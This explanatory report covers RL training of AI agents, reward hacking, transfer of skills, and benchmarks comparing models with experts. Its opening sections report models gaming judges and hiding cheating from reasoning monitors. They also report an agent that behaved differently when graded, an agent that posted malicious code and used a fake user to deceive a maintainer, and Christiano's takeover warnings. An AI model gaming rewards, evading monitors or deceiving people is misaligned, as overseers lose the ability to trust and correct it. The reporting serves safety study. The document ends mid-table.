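A developer can also check the scores with a second judge that plays no part in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a method for training with rubrics, uses a stronger judge from another model family. Every 20 steps, it grades the same responses as the training judge, and a growing gap between their scores is a warning. But the second judge may have the same biases. Scores on Arena-Hard, a general test, barely fell for some of the models that Wang and colleagues had taught to exploit a judge, possibly because Arena-Hard's judge rewarded the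 same features. A second judge with the same rubric also misses whatever the rubric omits.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write the same text with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the model learned and was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end of training, so it did not indicate when to stop training.

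Developers can also attack a grader before training begins, as with Surge's flip test or the attacker in *RubricArmor*. But a model in training makes millions of attempts and changes as it learns, so it may find tricks that neither method tested. Yang and colleagues explain that *Rubric Dropout* makes the rubric harder to game by leaving out a random part of it at each step. This should help when one criterion has a loophole, but probably less when the judge scores too generously on all of them.

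Reading the records of what a model did, including its written reasoning, catches cheating that scores don't reveal. In a benchmark by the researcher Kunvar Thaman, models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of reward hacking episodes, but not in the rest. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model can learn to cheat without writing about it. The records are also too long for people to read, so other models do most of the reading. According to Forlini, OpenAI's monitoring didn't reveal the July attack until an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

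The start-up Goodfire is trying to detect cheating from a model's internal activity rather than its written reasoning. Its researchers gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. Ordinary training taught the models to open the file almost every time. Goodfire then penalised the models whenever a small program detected signs of cheating in their internal activity. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that this sharply reduced cheating, but the models were about 1/300th the size of frontier ones. The program also recognises only patterns that researchers have already identified, and a model might learn to avoid them, as models have done with written reasoning.

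Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what a model learns from cheating that gets through. It doesn't make the accounts correct or the score meaningful. Later research cited by Rogero found that models trained this way can still misbehave, but only in certain contexts, and Anthropic recommends it as one of several safeguards.

### Fewer shortcuts and a warning

Before the July attack, Barber and Denain reported that models had become less likely to game their tasks over the previous year, though their interviewees still ranked gaming as their top concern. The low rates in Gray Swan's test suggest that the improvement has continued, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic.

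Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human preferences and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is much more worried. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody could stop them. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) sets out part of his argument, which is that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that punishing them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the July attack was close to how an attempted takeover would go, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or try to seize full control.

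In another case he described, an agent did treat a person as an obstacle. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software project. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the agent then created a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer that the code was reasonable.

Models can cheat less often but do more damage when they do. Even a low rate produces many incidents at the scale of current training. Reflection's four-week run included over 100 million rollouts, so gaming 0.8% of them would mean over 800,000 cases. Most would be as trivial as a typed zero, but a few can be serious, as happened in July.

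As far as the investigators could tell, the July agents were trying to get a passing score, and Hacker Opus misbehaved only when it expected to be graded. Neither is evidence of a model pursuing power for its own sake, although an agent could seize a great deal of control to secure a score. In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He says any probability he gives is a subjective opinion. His forecast also depends on how quickly AI speeds up its own development. He now puts the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from half two months earlier.

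## Testing what the training has taught

A model that earns its rewards without cheating may still learn little that is useful outside its training environment. After enough rollouts in CoreCraft, a model could learn the shop's odd spelling of "Vortex Labs" and its ten-result limit on searches. Those facts would raise its score only in that shop, while a habit of trying another spelling or checking whether a list is complete would help in any office. Developers need separate tests to tell which of these the model has learned.

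### New tasks, new environments and new kinds of work

The easiest test gives the model new tasks in the environment where it practised. Developers call these held-out tasks because they were kept out of the training. A good score shows that the model hasn't just memorised answers, but the model may still be relying on the odd spelling and the ten-result limit. Testing in a different environment, such as another shop with other tools, removes that advantage. Testing on a different kind of task, such as repairing software after training on office work, also removes the familiar subject. Improvement on kinds of task that weren't in the training is called transfer.

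Each score has to be compared with the same model's score before training, measured with the same tools, instructions and time limit. A model that scores 60% on an outside test after training hasn't improved if it scored 62% before.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the distance between training and test tasks matters. The researchers trained small models in one of five simple text environments, including a web shop, a simulated household and a crafting game, and tested them in the other four. When a model with 7 billion weights trained only on the web shop's easy tasks, its score on the hard tasks there rose from 17% to 78%. On average, training in one environment raised this model's score by 41 percentage points there and by 3.4 points in the others.

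### Gains reported by companies that sell the tasks

The largest claims of transfer come from companies that sell training data. The first two rows below are from Mehta and colleagues at Surge, and the third is from Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. The fourth is from a summary by Surge AI, and the last is from Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026), in *Expert data drives model performance*. Each pair of percentages shows scores before and after training.

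| Training tasks | Model | Held-out tasks | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 900 prompts with rubrics | Qwen3-4B | 57.9 → 73.4 | AdvancedIF 28.2 → 36.6; MultiChallenge 41.1 → 51.2 |
| CoreCraft | GLM 4.6 | 25.4 → 36.8 | BFCL Parallel 91.0 → 95.5; τ²-Bench Retail 68.7 → 76.1; Toolathlon 18.8 → 25.6 |
| 363 office tasks | Qwen3.5-122B | 10.0 → 27.5 | Toolathlon 22.2 → 31.8; BFCL-V4 55.7 → 59.2; SWE-Bench Pro 20.5 → 26.3 |
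| 1,465 tasks about PDF documents | Kimi K2.7 | 11.0 → 24.5 | GDPval 19.5 → 32.7 |
| 874 tasks for bankers, consultants and lawyers | GLM 4.6 | 3.8 → nearly double | None reported |

Surge trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion weights, on nine-tenths of its 1,000 ComplexConstraints prompts and tested it on the rest. The share of criteria it met rose by 15.5 points, almost to the level of a model about 60 times its size that hadn't had this training. It also gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two other tests of following instructions. The largest gain, 22.1 points, was in remembering an instruction over several turns of conversation, even though every training prompt was a single request. Mehta and colleagues suspect that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together or one at a time. They haven't tested this, and they trained the model only once, so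 they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

Mehta and colleagues describe AdvancedIF, one of the two outside tests, as independently designed, but Surge AI writes on its blog that Meta built the test in partnership with Surge. The gain on MultiChallenge is therefore better evidence.

After training in CoreCraft, GLM 4.6 gained 4.5 points on one outside test and 7.4 on another, τ²-Bench Retail, which is also about customer service in a shop. It gained 6.8 points on a third, Toolathlon, whose tasks, such as managing servers and grading coursework, are less like the training. Toolathlon has only 108 tasks, so that gain amounts to about seven.

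The office-work result is the most surprising, because none of the 363 training tasks involved software. Ritchie and colleagues attribute the gain in coding to better working habits. After training, the model ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts at SWE-Bench Pro, up from 38%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. In one task, the untrained model removed functions without checking whether other parts of the program still used them, while the trained model searched for those uses and updated them. In an analysis of how often homepage clicks led to store views, the untrained model calculated rates above 100%, flagged them as strange and carried on. The trained model divided the right way round.

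The coding gain is probably too large to be luck. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the untrained model had failed. Since the net gain was about 42 tasks, the trained model must also have failed about 35 that the untrained model had solved. Chance alone would rarely produce a split this uneven.

The cause is less certain. Before reinforcement learning, Surge had the model imitate 3,000 successful attempts at office tasks by another model, Kimi K2.6. Ritchie and colleagues compare the model before both stages with the model after both, so some of the better habits may have come from imitating Kimi. They also didn't train a second copy on an equal amount of coding work, and that training might have helped more. SWE-Bench Pro also has known leaks, so a short fix in the same files as the original could come from a better programmer or from an agent that found the original fix in the project's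 history.

Surge has since trained another model on 1,700 coding tasks and reports gains on all six external coding tests it tried, including a rise from 5% to 25% on SWE-Marathon. This is useful evidence that the training carries over to other coding tests, but not that it carries over to other kinds of work.

Mercor's experiment with the training company Applied Compute is a narrower test, because Mercor built both the training tasks and the test tasks, for the same professions. None of the 874 training tasks or their 50 simulated workplaces appeared in the 480-task test. The pass rate on corporate law tripled, and Foody and colleagues expect further gains from more data because the scores rose almost in a straight line. A single pass through 874 tasks is weak evidence for that forecast, and the overall pass rate was still under 8%.

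These companies stand to gain from good results. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* advertises "Published gains on public benchmarks". One of the products is a set of office environments called "Toolathlon", which is also the name of an outside test in the table. A seller can choose which results to publish and can build tasks that resemble public tests, though this doesn't make the figures false. No outside group appears to have repeated any of these experiments.

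### Results from groups that don't sell tasks

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), at Meta and several universities, got much worse results in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained a model with 8 billion weights in one of four text environments and tested it in the others, repeating every experiment three times. Scores rose by 20 to 61 points in the environment used for training but fell in 16 of 18 comparisons elsewhere. In one case, training on household chores cut the model's success in a web shop from 34% to 15%.

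Xi and colleagues traced one such loss to BabyAI, one of their environments, which lists the permitted actions at every step. A model trained there came to depend on the list, and its score in the web shop, which provides no list, fell from 29% to 10%. Training on search questions instead raised the web-shop score to 47%, because the model learned to search for key details rather than paste in the whole instruction.

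The Meta study also casts doubt on Surge's view that realism helps training transfer. Training on a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid preserved more of the model's other abilities than training in a realistic household. Transfer seemed to depend on how much the model had to read at each step and how long a plan the task required. To test the effect of reading, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to the environments, such as the colour of a wall. Average scores in unseen environments improved in all six experiments, though nearly all remained below those of the untrained model. CoreCraft's untidy records might help for the same reason, by giving the agent more to sort through. Liu and colleagues treat their explanation as tentative because they used only four environments.

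These studies don't refute Surge's results, because they used small models and trained each one in a single simple environment, whereas Surge used mostly larger models and more varied tasks. Training in varied environments does seem to protect a model. Xi and colleagues got good results in all five of their environments by training on them together, much as NVIDIA did with its 21.

It is harder to know which tasks lead to transfer. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, reinforcement learning on generated tasks, such as planning a trip, improved the model on three unfamiliar tests of tool use, but training only on search and code did not. Yet the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, says that training on about 120,000 coding environments also made the model better at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. The two teams used different models and tests, so the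 reports don't show which difference led to the different results. Luo and colleagues report that transfer is strong between mathematics, code and science, probably because models see so much of these subjects in pre-training. They also report that training on harder problems can make a model worse at simpler ones.

### The bet on general problem-solving

Dwarkesh Patel argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI labs are betting on much broader transfer. They hope training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce a model that can work on an open-ended problem for weeks, despite errors and ambiguity.

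Optimists accept that models learn inefficiently during training. But a laboratory pays for training once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions. Optimists care about how well the finished model learns within a session, which has been improving. If a model could keep six months of experience in its context (the text it can take into account at once), it might learn a job as a new employee does, without any change to its weights.

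Patel is sceptical because the training would have to carry over from office tasks to work that nobody can simulate, such as building a company. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. If training on short contexts doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, Patel sees little reason to expect training on office tasks to prepare it for business or politics. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark and regards the question as open.

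Chetan Rane, Scale AI's head of product for agents and environments, told Kantrowitz that "some amount of generalization happens" but that "there are fundamental limitations". He also sees laboratories' models growing less alike as some companies concentrate on coding and others on business or consumer uses. This is consistent with limited transfer, because the choice of tasks would hardly matter if any large collection of them made a model good at everything. But Scale has a commercial interest in this view, since it sells environments and customers need more of them if each kind of work requires its own.

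### Learning within a single run

ByteDance tested part of the optimists' argument with *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 tasks in areas such as science, software, professional work and games. The tasks take human experts an average of 57 hours. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours, submitting work and receiving feedback. The model's weights don't change, so the agent can learn only through its context and the files it keeps.

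The average score after t hours closely follows the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the level the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how sharply it rises. Suppose S_max is 60, t_mid is one hour and β is 1. The agent then scores 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 50 after five and 55 after eleven. Each further gain takes longer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve, with only 0.4 points of the gain in the last two hours. The curve describes averages over many tasks, while progress on a single task often stalls and then jumps.

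An agent with more time also gets more chances to be lucky. ByteDance therefore compared one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six two-hour attempts on 17 tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in the continuous runs and 36.1 with restarts, so it was making use of its earlier work. Another agent made 224 submissions while reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal. Only 27 brought a meaningful improvement, but together they helped raise the score from 42.8 to 67.0.

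Newer models also learn faster within a run. On 18 tasks where models made similar first attempts, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) improved about eight times as much over two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). ByteDance estimates that the leading models' learning speed doubles about every three months.

This is good evidence that agents learn within a session and are getting better at it, but it doesn't show that training in environments caused the improvement. Pre-training and larger contexts may have contributed. In a separate comparison, giving Opus 4.8 five times as much context added 4.4 points after 12 hours. The agents could also ask a hidden grader for feedback during the run, which someone starting a company can't do. Even the longest runs lasted 72 hours, far short of the six months the optimists have in mind.

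### What to ask before believing a claim of transfer

A buyer should ask for the following evidence:

- Scores before and after training on every outside test the seller ran, including those that got worse. "Up to 18.6 points" across twelve tests, as Surge AI advertises for one model, mainly describes the best result.
- Who built each outside test, and when the seller chose it. A test chosen before training is more convincing than one picked afterwards from a longer list.
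- Results from several training runs, and the number of tasks in each test. On 100 tasks, a rise from 30 passes to 36 could easily be luck.
- A copy of the model trained with the same amount of computing on other tasks. If the seller began with worked examples, the buyer also needs the score after that stage alone, to see what reinforcement learning added.
- Records of the newly successful attempts, so that someone can look for copied answers and other shortcuts.

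The buyer should also keep a private set of tasks, drawn from the work it wants the model to do, in software the seller has never seen. It can then train a model on a sample of the seller's data and test the model on those tasks before paying for the rest.

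## Evidence that models are overtaking the experts who test them

A linguist who helped train OpenAI's o3 model told The Information in 2025 that "it feels like we're training models to replace ourselves." He said he used to find three or four linguistics tasks a week that o3 couldn't do, but with GPT-5 he found only one or two.

### What the linguist's account is worth

If OpenAI had paid him $4,000 a week, a task that stumped the model would have cost about $1,140 with o3 and $2,670 with GPT-5, using the middle of each range. Laboratories typically pay $200 to $2,000 for a task, but they might still hire him at the GPT-5 figure. If a laboratory also spends $2,400 on computing for each task, as Mechanize estimated, its total cost per task rises 43%, from about $3,540 to $5,070.

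The account is weak evidence that models are getting harder to stump. It is one person's recollection of small numbers in one field, and a bad week with o3 produced only one more task than a good week with GPT-5. He may have used up his best ideas on o3. His count also depends on how many attempts he gave each model and whether anyone checked his answers.

Experts elsewhere could still write tasks that models failed. Even the strongest model failed about 60% of Surge's ComplexConstraints tasks, for example. But a model fails one of these tasks if it misses any of the many criteria, which makes it easier to stump than with a single-answer question.

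### Fooling a model, round by round

Years before GPT-5, researchers were measuring how hard it is to stump a model. In adversarial data collection, people write examples to fool a particular model, and others check that the examples are sound.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used a simple reading task. The model reads a short passage and a sentence, then decides whether the sentence is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A paid writer gets the passage and one of these labels, and has to write a sentence that fits the label but that the model will misjudge. For a passage about the assassination of a Mexican journalist, one writer wrote that another individual had "laid waste to" him. The sentence was correct, but the model answered "neither", probably because it didn't recognize the idiom.

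At least two other people checked each example that fooled the model. After each of the first two rounds, the researchers trained stronger models, partly on the examples they had just collected, and had the writers try to fool those.

| Round | Examples that seemed to fool the model | Confirmed by other people | Average tries per passage | Average time per confirmed example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
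| 1 (Wikipedia) | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 3 min 19 s |
| 2 (Wikipedia) | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 5 min 55 s |
| 3 (all sources) | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 4 min 44 s |
| 3 (Wikipedia only) | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 | 5 min 37 s |

The confirmed rate fell by more than half between the first two rounds, and the time per confirmed example rose by almost 80%. The number of tries increased partly because the rules allowed writers five tries in the first round and ten after that.

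The table also shows why checking matters more as models improve. On Wikipedia passages, 62% of the apparent failures were genuine in the first round, but only 47% in the third. The share fell mainly because genuine failures became rarer. The writers didn't become much more careless, since unconfirmed examples made up 8 to 11% of everything they wrote in every round.

A falling success rate could also mean that the writers were running out of ideas. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes an experiment that helps distinguish the two explanations. Crowd workers wrote 550 examples about the same ten passages in each of 20 rounds. Their success rate stayed roughly constant against a model that the researchers left unchanged, but fell against one they kept updating.

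This makes the linguist's account more believable, since it shows that better models can reduce the rate even when the writers don't run out of ideas. Unlike a crowd, though, a single linguist has no one to take over if he runs out. The experiment also suggests another reason for his difficulty. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 on the tasks he had submitted that defeated o3, his best material would no longer work.

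In *Dynabench* (2021), Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues introduced an open platform for collecting such examples and wrote that fooling models was "not as easy as it used to be". They predicted that linguists skilled at finding models' weaknesses would become essential, which is close to the job the linguist later did for OpenAI. In 2019 an untrained writer needed about five minutes to fool a model. The linguist needed 20 to 40 hours per task, based on one or two tasks in a 40-hour week. The gap is very large, though his tasks were surely more elaborate, so the two times measure different kinds of work.

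However, the models of 2019 still read much worse than people. Kiela and colleagues point out that some scored over 90% on ordinary tests of the same reading skill but under 50% on the examples from the second and third rounds. Writers nonetheless failed to stump such models more than nine times in ten, so a low success rate is poor evidence that a model has caught up with the people trying to stump it.

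How easily people can stump a model also depends on the kind of task. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021) reports that people needed about five tries and four minutes to find a question about a picture that a model answered incorrectly. A far higher share of their questions fooled the model than in *Adversarial NLI*.

Models still have trouble with pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a family of four related prompts. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Someone with no expertise can therefore still stump a frontier model, at least if one failure in several attempts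 counts.

### Seventy thousand attempts to defeat the models

Humanity's Last Exam was a much larger attempt to stump models. Nearly 1,000 experts from over 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also be a co-author of the paper.

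Contributors first tried each question on several leading models. A question went forward only if all the models failed or, for multiple-choice questions, if they did worse on average than random guessing. The exam's organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, about 19% of which stumped the models. After two rounds of human review, they published 2,500 questions and held back others to detect models that had memorised the public ones.

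The questions are often very specialised. One is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires identifying every closed syllable in a verse of a Hebrew psalm, based on recent research on its medieval pronunciation.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full exam, 8.0%. The organisers thought models might pass 50% by the end of that year, which was slightly too early. SciTechDaily's *Don’t Panic Yet* (2026) put Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 40–50% in February 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented in November, scored 74.2% with tools.

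o1 had no tools, so the rise from 8% to 74.2% isn't a like-for-like comparison. Vellum, a software company, reports that the previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them. Tools added about four points, so most of the improvement since o1 came from the models.

Test conditions also affect scores. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 53% in an independent run in which it refused to answer 9% of the questions. Anthropic reported about 57% for the model without tools, and the refusals could explain the difference.

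The early scores were also low by design, since the organisers had removed the questions that models could answer. A model that gets a question right half the time may get it wrong during the check and right later, so some of the rise would have happened even if models hadn't improved. That could account for only a few points, because the tested models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the full exam soon after the selection.

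The exam supports the claim that models are getting harder to stump, because the best models now correctly answer most of the questions that models got wrong in 2024. The main objection is that these questions are old. To measure how much harder it has become to write new ones, the organisers could ask a similar group of experts to make another 70,000 attempts against today's models and see whether the share that succeed has fallen from 19% to, say, 5% or 1%. Some of the exam's official answers are also wrong, which makes the score harder to interpret.

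The organisers wrote that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with checkable answers, but not the ability to do research independently. A score of 74.2% is therefore not evidence that models do experts' jobs better.

GPQA, an older exam of graduate-level science questions, can no longer separate the best models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called it "clearly saturated" in May 2026. Figures from Anthropic, reproduced in CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review*, put four leading models between 91.3% and 94.5% on GPQA Diamond, its best-known subset. Scores for the same four ranged from 41.4% to 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, so the newer exam could still separate them.

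Epoch AI argues that the usual method for building such tests no longer works. That method was to write text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can do within several hours but models can't. A linguistics question with one right answer fits that description closely, so the linguist was looking for new tasks where they were becoming scarcest. His experience may not apply to people who write tasks that involve pictures, take weeks or are hard to grade.

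### When doctors could no longer improve the answer

Comparing models with experts, rather than with an exam's answer key, requires giving both the same work. OpenAI did this in 2025 with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic medical conversations. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to write the conversations and about 48,000 scoring criteria, and GPT-4.1 used the criteria to grade responses.

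The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes how OpenAI compared models with doctors. Some doctors wrote replies from scratch, and others tried to improve a model's reply. The doctors who worked unaided scored lowest. Editing improved the replies of models from September 2024, but no longer helped with those of the April 2025 models, o3 and GPT-4.1.

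This is some of the best evidence that individual experts are losing the ability to judge a model's work, because improving a reply requires seeing what is wrong with it. The April replies still had plenty of faults by the test's standard. The best model, o3, scored 0.60, missing about 40% of the available points. Doctors wrote the criteria for the test, yet a doctor working alone with the finished reply couldn't find enough of what was missing to raise the score.

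But the doctors may have made improvements that the criteria didn't reward. A doctor who cut a long reply to the two sentences a frightened patient needs to read could lose points for everything removed. The Decoder also reports OpenAI's own objection that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. HealthBench therefore shows that models are better at one kind of writing, not that they are better at a doctor's job, which includes examinations that can reveal something the patient never mentioned.

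In 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which is closer to doctors' own work. Its 525 tasks cover consultation, writing and documentation, and medical research, and are drawn from real conversations with clinicians. Corti, which sells a competing medical model, says in *Symphony outperforms OpenAI on HealthBench* that at least three doctors wrote and settled the criteria for each response, over three rounds of review.

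About a third of the examples come from doctors who were looking for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI oversampled the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT made for clinicians, compared with 43.7 for doctors with unlimited time and internet access.

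The doctors found conversations on which the best system lost about 41 of 100 points, but their own replies lost 56. These results suggest that the model does this part of the job better than the doctors do, even though they can still find its weaknesses.

*OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, published by Becker's, notes the main objection, that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. GPT-5.4 without the clinicians' version of ChatGPT scored 48.1, compared with 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.1 for Grok 4.2. The clinicians' version therefore accounted for 11 of the 15 points by which OpenAI's model beat the doctors. Gemini scored practically the same as the doctors, so the result doesn't hold equally for every frontier model.

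OpenAI also ran a separate comparison judged by doctors instead of a model. One group of doctors wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access, and a second group rated them against replies from GPT-5.5 Instant. The second group preferred the model's replies for accuracy, clarity, completeness, following instructions and helping with health decisions. The newsletter AI-Rx is sceptical, citing a study in which language models failed 80–100% of the time at differential diagnosis (listing and weighing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms), so a model might be bad at reaching a diagnosis even if it is very good at explaining one.

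### Professionals' work, compared blind

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers many more professions, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks are based on real work by people with an average of 14 years' experience, and each takes a professional seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of them and used these for the main comparison.

*GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reproduces several tasks. In one, an auditor receives a spreadsheet of a bank's financial-crime risk measures and has to calculate how large a sample to test, then pick the rows according to a list of conditions. In another, a sound technician designs a portable monitoring system costing under $3,000 for two singers in a touring band, and includes a wiring diagram and a cost breakdown.

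Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Three graders judged each of three attempts at every task, or 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Grading one model this way would cost around $220,000 at Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour.

The main result is the share of comparisons with professionals' work that the model won or tied. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* says OpenAI's models started at roughly 10%. *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans* gives 40.6% for the strongest version of GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with 47.6%. In December 2025, Arora reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. That figure includes ties, but the professional won outright in only 29% of comparisons, down from 52% against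 Opus 4.1.

Of these tests, GDPval most directly supports the claim that models do experts' work better than the experts do, because its tasks come from actual jobs and people who do those jobs compare the results. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how consistent the graders are. Patwardhan and colleagues found that two human experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and that OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

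A simple model shows what 71% implies. Suppose each comparison has a right verdict and two possible outcomes, and each grader independently reaches the right verdict with probability q. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.71 when q is about 0.82, so each grader would be wrong almost one time in five. If w is the share of comparisons the model really deserves to win or tie, the graders will report

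wq + (1 − w)(1 − q)

If q is 0.82, a reported 70.9% corresponds to a true share of about 82%, and a reported 47.6% to about 46%. Random mistakes pull every result towards 50%, so they would make GPT-5.2's lead look smaller than it is.

However, the graders' mistakes may not be random. Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 did best on accuracy, yet Opus 4.1 scored seven points higher overall. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When OpenAI told the model to check its files and correct faults like these, its win rate rose by five points. If graders favour a polished document over a correct one, the scores overstate the quality of the models' work.

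The comparison wasn't fully blind either. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised a model's style could have marked it up or down.

The main objection is that the tasks leave out part of the work. Each prompt contains everything the model needs to know, such as the list of conditions for the auditor's sample. In a real audit, someone first has to work out which conditions matter, perhaps by asking a colleague what went wrong last year. GDPval excludes tasks that need private personal data, a company's own software, conversation with other people or much unwritten knowledge. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did worse when the prompt gave them less context. A model could therefore beat experts on well-specified assignments and still fail at much of the surrounding job,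 and models still fail many longer workplace tests.

Since then, others have used models to grade GDPval tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare each AI system's work with an expert's. The researchers checked its judgments against those of two other inexpensive models, and each pair of models agreed 72–77% of the time. OpenAI's human experts agreed with one another slightly less often, but models often share the same mistakes, so their higher agreement doesn't show that they grade more accurately than people.

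GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, rates models against one another. CodingFleet lists ratings of 1,932 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,314 to 1,890 for three other models. These ratings rank the models but don't show how any of them compares with a professional.

OpenAI has also moved on to GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. This gain can't be added to the 70.9% from December 2025, because the tasks are different. It also compares two models, so it doesn't show how often a consultant would still have done the project better.

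## Tasks on which experts still defeat the models

GDPval gives the model everything it needs in the prompt, which OpenAI acknowledges is a limitation. When a model has to find the material itself, experts can still write tasks that it usually fails.

### A company sale with 2,000 files

GDPx, a test SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026, covers 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026, *GDPx*) left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the fields where the strongest models pay off most. The test's website (SemiAnalysis, *GDPx*) lists 206 tasks from 14 specialised data companies. Each model attempts each task three times, with a default limit of eight hours. Its score is its average pass rate, with every field counting equally. The best model, Claude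 Opus 5.5, scored 12%.

In the finance tasks described in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, a private equity fund, which buys companies to sell them later at a profit, is paying $880 million for roughly 62% of a snack company. The agent has to find the facts in about 2,000 deal files, as a junior associate would.

An invented request shows what can go wrong. A partner asks what the fund's stake is worth at 12 times the company's annual profit. The agent finds a profit of $120 million in a spreadsheet, but that figure includes a one-off insurance payment of $12 million. The accountants asked everyone to leave the payment out, in an email three folders away that the agent never opens. As a result, it values the company $144 million too high and the fund's share about $89 million too high. Its multiplication is correct and its memo reads well, but every later figure that depends on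 the profit is also wrong, including the expected return and the debt the company can afford.

### Other tests built from professional work

For Agents' Last Exam, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), led from the University of California, Berkeley, asked more than 250 experts for finished projects that had taken them days or weeks. The exam has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. Only about a tenth are public, so that developers can't train on the rest. In one task, the agent plans the path of a tool that cuts a part from a block of material. If a simulation shows a collision, the score is 0. Otherwise a program compares the part with a hidden reference, and 70% of the score depends on how much of the surface is within 0.3 mm of the reference. The best system in the paper, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, got full credit on 24.0% of the public tasks. No system passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks.

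Mercor's test, described in *APEX-Agents* (2026), began with 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Teams of these professionals carried out a project in roles such as partner and associate, then wrote tasks based on the project's files.

Surge AI's GDP.pdf consists of 100 requests about documents such as loan agreements and hospital discharge summaries. Doctors, lawyers, insurance adjusters and other professionals wrote and graded them, based on their own work. The tasks in Surge's *DAYJOB* (2026) are longer and end in a finished product, such as a credit memo or an appeal letter. In the tax version, the agent also has to notice issues that the client may have overlooked.

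The latest scores below, apart from GDPx's, come from Surge AI's *Benchmarks*, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

| Test | Tasks | What counts as a pass | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
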